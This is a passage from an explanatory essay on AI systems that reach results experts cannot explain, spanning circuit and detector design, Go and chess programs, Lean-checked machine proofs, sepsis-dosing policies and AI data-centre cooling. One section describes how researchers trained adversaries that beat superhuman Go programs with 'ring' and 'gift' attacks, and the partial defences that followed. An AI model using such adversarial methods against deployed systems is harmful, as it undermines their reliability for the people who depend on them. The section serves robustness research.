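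An unexplained design is also hard to modify. An engineer who wants a conventional filter to work at a slightly lower frequency knows which piece to lengthen. With a pixelated filter, it may be easier to run the search again. That is reasonable when a search takes six minutes and the part is cheap, but it would be a poor solution for a gravitational-wave detector, because the original searches took about 1.5 million processor-hours and a new layout could mean rebuilding the instrument.

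The need for an explanation also depends on the kind of device. A filter made only of metal treats each frequency separately and in proportion to its strength. Engineers can therefore measure it across the whole frequency range and work out how it will respond to any ordinary signal, at least at the test temperature. An amplifier responds differently to strong and weak signals, so engineers have to test many more combinations. Feedback, as in Thompson's circuit, makes it even harder to cover every case.

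Even a partial explanation helps predict how a design will behave outside the range in which it was tested. Nobody could say exactly how Thompson's circuit worked, but anyone who knew that it measured time using properties that change with temperature could predict that it might malfunction on a cold day.

### Finding a principle afterwards

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring the electric field just above their filter, using a tiny crystal that changes the polarisation of light when a field passes through it. At frequencies the filter lets through, the signal followed a continuous path of metal pixels from input to output. A gap one pixel wide surrounded the path, with isolated pieces of metal beyond it. Near the cut-off frequency, a standing wave formed, and at higher frequencies the energy stayed close to the input.

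This looks like a familiar kind of filter made from neighbouring strips of metal, although nobody had put such strips into the search. Zhou and colleagues think the isolated pixels slow the wave down by storing charge. They could test this by building a copy without those pixels.

Krenn and colleagues used their simulator to remove every element that had little effect on sensitivity, then worked out what the remaining ones did. In the supernova detector, light pressure moves mirrors weighing only 10 grams. To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave the mirrors infinite mass so that light could not move them. By comparing the two versions, they found that the movement amplified the signal about a thousandfold while adding relatively little noise. They describe the mechanism as a new generalisation of the optical spring, an effect physicists already knew.

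Most of the detectors they examined also feed laser light into the arms from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. When the researchers put Voyager's arrangement into the general-purpose design, its response to gravitational waves stayed the same. The advantages of the unusual layout are therefore practical, because it can use two 36-watt lasers instead of one 152-watt laser and has one fewer setting to control. Keeping two lasers synchronized might be difficult with current technology, so the researchers suggest splitting a single laser near the corner. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar arrangement decades earlier.

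Simplifying a design enough to explain it can reduce its performance. The simplified detector for neutron-star mergers is only half as sensitive as the original, so its explanation doesn't cover everything the search found. Engineers may be able to ask for a more understandable design from the start. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a conference paper from Sengupta's group that, according to its title, presents a way to vary a circuit's style from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive".

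## Go, chess and mathematics: correct results that experts cannot explain

Engineers can check an unexplained filter by measuring it. A move in Go or chess is harder to check because the game could continue in too many ways to work through them all. Programs therefore estimate how good a move is, and the main reason to trust their estimates is that they keep winning. Mathematicians have a stronger test, since a computer can check every step of a proof even if no person can follow the argument.

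### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals usually played this kind of move closer to the edge. On the fifth line it seemed to give Lee secure territory along the fourth line, so commentators at first took it for a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

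AlphaGo made such estimates with a neural network trained on human games. A second network estimated the chance of winning from any position. The program combined the two in a search that simulated a great many continuations. At each position, it next explored the move with the highest

average value + c × p × √N / (1 + n),

where the average value comes from the continuations explored so far, p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that look likely but that the search has rarely tried.

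An invented example shows how an unlikely move can still be chosen. Suppose that c is 1, the favourite move has p = 0.5 and has received all the simulations so far, and an untried move starts with a value 0.05 below the favourite's. If the untried move has p = 0.1, the search will try it after about six simulations. If p is 0.0001, the search will try it after about 260,000. If the move then does well, its average value rises and the search returns to it more often. It can then become the most explored move, which is the one AlphaGo plays. Human habits therefore influence which moves the search tries first, but don't exclude any.

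AlphaGo won the game and later the match, by four games to one. A win is weak evidence that any one of the winner's hundred or so moves was good. Lee's only victory, in the fourth game, also came after an unexpected move, to which AlphaGo replied badly. Later results are better evidence that the programs' judgement was sounder than human convention. As *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts, the AlphaGo Master version beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules and self-play alone, then beat Master 89–11. Ke Jie concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

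### How human play changed

If the programs had found better ways to play, people who studied them should have improved. Shin and colleagues tested this in a 2023 PNAS paper, using 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, human decisions stayed about as good for 66 years and began to improve after 2016–2017, according to Scientific American. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

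The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that strengthen the evidence. In one, the quality of play was roughly stable until a free program became available in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. In the other, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

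Some of the improvement may be copying. A player who memorised a program's opening would score well on both of Shin and colleagues' measures, because the moves would be new to human Go and the program would rate them highly. Human moves have become much more like the programs' moves since 2017. Copying good moves makes someone a better player, but it doesn't require understanding why the moves are good. A program also cannot use its own ratings to detect its own mistakes.

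### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use the chess program AlphaZero to learn concepts that human players had not discovered. They looked for these concepts in its neural network, which converts each chess position into thousands of numbers. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, for these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

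The weights came from comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had searched and rejected. If z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the list after t moves of a rejected one, the weights had to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

This inequality describes a plan that increases the concept. The researchers reversed it for plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. Among the lists of weights that met these conditions, they preferred those with few nonzero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

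Most of the resulting concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They started only from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to improve its play more than training on random positions did.
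3. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

The second filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the third removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. The third filter is a mathematical substitute for novelty. A concept passes if it is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in a sample of human games, so a person may already have had the idea.

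Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
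|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the gains and losses in their results imply one of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be larger than chance would usually produce.

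It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Seeing a series of strange but strong moves may have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but think that such experienced players would be less affected than others. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have tested this better. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. But the scores may understate what the players learned. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

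One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness in this way. More unusually, in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and simply continues to develop its pieces. White is better after this sacrifice with the Black pawn on its new square, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

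The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues could describe the idea only roughly, and they admit it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. The player may have learned to use the concept without anyone being able to define it.

### Beating a superhuman program

Strange moves from a strong game program are not always good, either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. A player rated 1,285 points below an opponent should win about one game in 1,600. Yet people have found a way to beat several superhuman Go programs consistently.

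Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*) trained a program, called the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

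The first adversary got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the corrected program. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

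Against the corrected program, the ring attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search made the attack less successful but was not a practical defence. With ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the original KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

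The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the research group's Go expert, learned the method from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the ring attack against several more programs. People can carry it out because it is a general plan, not a long sequence of exact moves, and because they can easily see the danger to the ring.

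### Partial defences

KataGo's developers then started a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This made the program almost immune to the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new adversaries could still beat it. The researchers also trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a weakness and the program then learned to defend against it. The table gives results from both papers. About 64 simulations per move are enough for superhuman play.

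| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version after nine rounds | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
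| Version after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from capturing a stone in return. The rings in the other attacks differ in size and in the stones inside them. A person would hardly notice these differences, but a defence KataGo learned against one ring often failed against another.

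Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, and the ring attack still worked. They suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake. Their defences made some attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply, but the attackers needed far less computation than the defenders. The separately trained attack in the last row used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat.

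An average win rate barely reflects performance in such rare positions. They may never occur in an ordinary test, but an opponent who can steer the game towards them will win far more often than the average suggests. Elo ratings also hide the problem, because they rank all players on a single scale. No such scale can represent an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

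KataGo's 99% confidence in lost positions is also a reason to be cautious about any single unexplained move, because the program gives much the same kind of estimate for a brilliant move as for a blunder. When the outcome matters, people need a check that doesn't come from the same program.

### How a computer certifies a proof

Proof assistants give mathematicians such a check. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. A proof assistant represents a mathematical statement as a type, which describes what a piece of data must be like, and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. The computer checks the proof by checking that the program has the right type.

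For example, a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), so a + b is even. To prove this in Lean, someone supplies m + n as the whole number k and names the rule that allows factoring out the 2. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from basic axioms. This check doesn't require an explanation of why the proof works, so the kernel can check a proof of any length in the same way.

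Mathematicians were using proof assistants before AI systems could write proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Tom Hales turned to computer checking after journal referees spent years on his proof about the densest way to pack spheres and could not certify all of it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check a proof because no one else knew the area well enough, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. After half a year they found it correct.

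AI has made these checks more important because bad writing is no longer a reliable sign of a bad proof. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that bad mathematicians usually write badly too, whereas AI systems can produce a wrong argument that looks convincing. How well an argument is written does not affect the result of a kernel's check. A kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

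A greater risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Suppose someone defined an even number as 2k but allowed k to be a fraction. Every whole number would then be even, and the kernel would still correctly accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, although the theorem would be worthless. A person therefore has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and any extra assumptions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, though it can require an expert.

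### Which machine-written proofs have been checked

This division of labour was tested in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The 167-year-old hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that he published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. The next day, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Other mathematicians were still assessing the claim at the end of November.

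OpenAI's results are more mixed. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Experts found impressive work, but also mistakes and unreadable texts, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The collection as a whole therefore cannot be treated as verified, and each result needs to be checked separately.

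Even a result with a Lean proof can cause confusion. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found they did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean check applies only to the proof in the code, and the one in the paper would have to be checked separately.

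| Claimed result in 2026 | Who announced it | State of checking by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI, September | Lean code published, but it differs from the paper |
| A special case of the Hodge conjecture | OpenAI, October | Not verified |
| Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions | OpenAI, October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Disproof of the exponential time hypothesis | OpenAI, October | Proof released for experts to study |
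| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI, October | 1,147-page proof withheld while five physicists review it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge at Anthropic, November | Lean's developers report that the code passes; wider assessment continues |

*Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ* (mosregtoday.ru) reports the status of the Hodge result and summarises the Financial Times report. The two proofs that OpenAI released on 26 October may well be right, but specialists could take a long time to read them. Nobody outside the review can assess the Yang–Mills proof.

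### Being right without knowing why

The Hodge result removed some technical obstacles from the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone yet understood the proof. He thought it was good for mathematics to have the problem solved, but said the way it happened had left the field in a very strange position.

A mathematician can use a certified theorem without understanding its proof, just as an engineer can use a filter that passed its measurements. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods that might work on other problems, and a certificate doesn't provide those methods. Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, argues that it matters both whether a result is true and why. She also regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures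 that people built.

In a lecture in October, Tao said that solving problems is only a means to other ends, and that optimising for it alone had become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College, complained that AI companies were doing only part of the job. Marcus du Sautoy is more optimistic. He says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

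Physicists rely less on proof. The Yang–Mills result changes little for many of them, because the theory already makes predictions that match measurements. Krenn, whose group simplified its computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors to find out how they worked, still considers understanding essential. 72news.ru, summarising an extract in MIT Technology Review from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, reports that he expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this unacceptable, since the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes that new tools, perhaps neural networks, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

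*The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on the same subject, argues that discoveries nobody can interpret will remain unused. Its own example of metformin suggests this is too strong. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors could rely on clinical trials and long experience instead. The warning is more convincing for results that come too fast to test, or that are expressed in concepts nobody can derive a test from.

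The chess study offers one way to recover some understanding, but Been Kim, who worked on it, acknowledges its limits. Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle with a known best move. A scientist who learned to solve problems this way would also have to explain the method to colleagues, whereas a grandmaster can be satisfied with finding better moves.

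## Sepsis treatment and data-centre cooling: departing from expert practice

A mathematician can have a computer check a strange proof before relying on it, but doctors have no equivalent check for an unusual drug dose. In 2018 researchers reported on two programs that departed from expert practice. One recommended doses for patients with sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Its developers could only estimate its effect from records of what doctors had done. The other ran the cooling equipment in several of Google's data centres, where engineers could measure its effect directly and limit the damage from a bad decision.

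### Learning doses from hospital records

As well as antibiotics, doctors give sepsis patients fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows the best balance between the two, and practice varies widely. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked for better doses with a program called the AI Clinician. They used reinforcement learning, but the program never gave anyone a drug. It learned from doses that doctors had chosen during 17,083 stays in intensive care at a Boston hospital:

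1. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. They described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar cases, called states.
3. The researchers defined 25 actions by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each was none.
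4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state, died or were well enough to leave. They excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty of 100 if not. A program then worked out which action in each state led to the highest expected total.

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the proportion of patients in state s who moved to state s′ after action a, and R(s′) the reward on arriving there. The value of an action is then

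Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × (highest Q available in s′)],

where the sum runs over all the states s′. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. In each state, the policy picks the action with the highest Q. Because the calculation looks ahead, it can reject a dose that improves the next blood pressure reading but makes death more likely later. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argue that doctors often get this balance wrong by giving too much fluid.

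On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a test on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended them 30% of the time. Its policy had an estimated average score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

If we ignore the discount, a score of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die, which is about half the actual rate of 16.4% in these hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths for 10 to 15 years, so halving them would be extraordinary, and the claim needs strong evidence.

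They also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations. This is weaker evidence for the recommendations than it seems, because doctors may depart from a typical dose when a patient is unusually ill, and the illness rather than the dose may then explain the higher death rate. The comparison also averaged each patient's doses over the whole stay. As the 2019 paper acknowledges, a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

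### Estimating a policy from someone else's decisions

The estimated scores came from off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate the results of another. The commonest kind, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For a patient with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, the weight is

w = [π₁(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π₁(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] × …,

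where π₀ is the probability that doctors choose the action in that state and π₁ is the probability that the new policy does. The weighted version of the method then estimates the new policy's value as

(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where G is each patient's total reward.

If the new policy always chooses one action per state, π₁ is zero for every other action. A patient's weight drops to zero the first time the doctor chooses a dose the policy would not have chosen. The estimate therefore uses only patients whose doctors' choices matched the new policy at every step. The table shows how many such patients there would be among 10,000. Records in the Boston data average about fourteen steps.

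| Chance that doctors choose the recommended dose at each step | Matching histories after 5 steps | After 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,277 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 313 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | practically none |

If doctors chose the policy's treatment with probability 0.2 at each of five steps, only about three of 10,000 patients would have histories that match the policy throughout. If all three survived, the estimated death rate would be zero, but a single death would raise it to 33%. Old records therefore provide less evidence about a policy the more it departs from ordinary practice. A policy close to it has thousands of matching histories, but doctors can learn less from it.

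Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by evaluating a policy that follows the AI Clinician 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions, which gives every patient some weight. But if doctors were equally likely to choose either of two doses, giving the one that was not recommended still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than giving the recommended one. Patients whose treatment differed from the recommendations therefore have very little effect on the result.

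In the 2019 paper, Komorowski and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician could only recommend doses that doctors had used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. This limit prevents the program from recommending a dose nobody has tried, but the program can still recommend an untried sequence of doses. If doctors choose the recommended dose 5% of the time at each of five steps, about three patients in ten million receive the whole sequence.

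Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities either, so the researchers estimated them from the records. They repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates, and the lower confidence limit for the AI Clinician was above the upper limit for the doctors in only 66.4% of them. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reviews several refinements of importance sampling and concludes that all of them are unreliable for sepsis treatment.

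### When never treating anyone looks best

Jeter and colleagues raised a sharper objection in 2019. They built their own version of the system and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. To see how this can happen, suppose that 900 patients have mild sepsis and get no drugs, and 18 of them die. Another 100 are critically ill and get drugs, and 40 of them die. The doctors' overall death rate is 5.8%. Only the 900 mild cases match the no-drug policy, so its estimated death rate is 2%, although nearly all the critical patients might die without drugs.

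*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same warning about policies that withhold treatment from critically ill patients, and therefore does not use off-policy evaluation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a case where training produced such a policy, which recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

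Komorowski and colleagues reply that this effect cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These are fair points about the no-drug policy, but they don't remove the general difficulty that doctors choose treatments for reasons missing from the records, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still calls this the core problem of the field.

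Patients lose water through their skin and breath, and no device records it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, a program working from the electronic record might therefore advise more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

Rarely used doses cause a different error. Suppose that 20% of patients in some state die whatever dose they receive, and that doctors gave one unusual dose to only five of them. The chance that all five survived, making the dose look perfect, is 33%. If doctors tried ten such doses on five patients each, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 98%, and a program that picks the dose with the highest estimated value will pick a dose like that.

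In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined a recent sepsis model together with clinicians. They looked for cases where it recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results, then compared its simulated patients with the real ones. The model tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, perhaps because of small samples. It also predicted that some patients would leave hospital without first coming off vasopressors, which is medically implausible.

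An overall accuracy check would not have revealed such errors. When Komorowski and colleagues used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, the death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This close match is for the treatments doctors usually gave. Like the network that predicted undisturbed orbits, the model could be accurate for those treatments and still be wrong about what would happen under a different policy.

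In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective trials.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

Some of the same researchers later added explicit safety limits. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked clinical experts to define decisions that would probably be dangerous, then counted how often doctors had made those decisions in the Boston data.

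| Decision defined as unsafe | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

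The original AI Clinician also recommended these unsafe decisions, at 20,079 of 984,269 points in the records (about 2.0%), compared with 21,489 (about 2.2%) for the doctors. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 for each unsafe decision, and the number fell to 18,929 (about 1.9%).

A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so a 30-point penalty is outweighed whenever the program estimates that the dangerous dose would raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. An error in the records could produce such an estimate. Removing the dose from the list of options would rule it out, but some patients need unusual treatment. For example, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain.

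The labels are uncertain for the same reason. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases in the first row, and they are unlikely to have been careless that often. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other ways. Some were probably near the end of life, despite attempts to exclude such patients.

The new policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the old one and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues take this as evidence that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. But the new score subtracts the penalties, so it doesn't show whether the restrictions reduced survival, or by how much. All three scores also came from off-policy evaluation, and the doctors had scored 56.9 in the earlier study, in different hospitals, so it would be unwise to read any of these numbers as a survival rate.

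### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and sometimes add a second one, vasopressin. In a later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to make a narrower decision, which was whether to start vasopressin each hour. They trained it on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

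| In the test hospitals | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time of starting, after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors' decisions agreed with the program's, the odds of death were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Agreement is easier with two options each hour than with 25. Yet the doctor and the program chose the same hour to start vasopressin for only 14% of the 2,362 patients for whom both started it.

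The result also depended on choices in the analysis. When Kalimouttou and colleagues made later rewards count less, the reduction in the odds shrank to 9% and could have been due to chance. The link with survival was also not statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole finding if it was linked to both agreement and death by a ratio of about 1.46. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it.

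Earlier randomised trials are another reason for doubt. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a combined analysis in which drugs of this type reduced deaths by about 5%, but the margin of error included no effect. The guide calls the 2025 result better than expected and advises caution, though timing might explain part of the difference. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

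A randomised trial called VASSPR can test part of the idea. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support starting earlier, as the program recommends, but it wouldn't show that the program picks the right hour for each patient, because the trial compares two fixed thresholds.

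The researchers behind the 2025 study plan to introduce their model in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, although their paper says that bedside use first requires randomised trials. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how doctors respond to such advice. Critical care physicians chose treatments for patient cases, with experts' ratings of the possible doses as the standard. The study estimated the value of the AI's own recommendations from held-out records, so it has the same difficulty with unfamiliar treatments.

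### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google's program began recommending how to run fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. Operators decided whether to follow its recommendations, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the program now ran the equipment itself.

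Cooling Post reports that the program collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks then predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the program picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the settings before applying them. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*, other networks predict temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program can avoid settings that would exceed the operating limits. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that a person can also take over.

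Under automatic control, savings started at about 12% and rose to about 30% over nine months as the program gathered more data. The earlier 40% may have been measured against a different baseline, so these figures don't show that operators saved more with advice alone.

The program used the same equipment as the operators, so its energy savings must have come from settings they had not been using. Such a program might, for instance, run several machines below full power instead of a few at full power, or make colder water than usual in cold weather. The meters show within hours whether an unusual combination of settings saves energy, and the sensors show whether the room stays cool.

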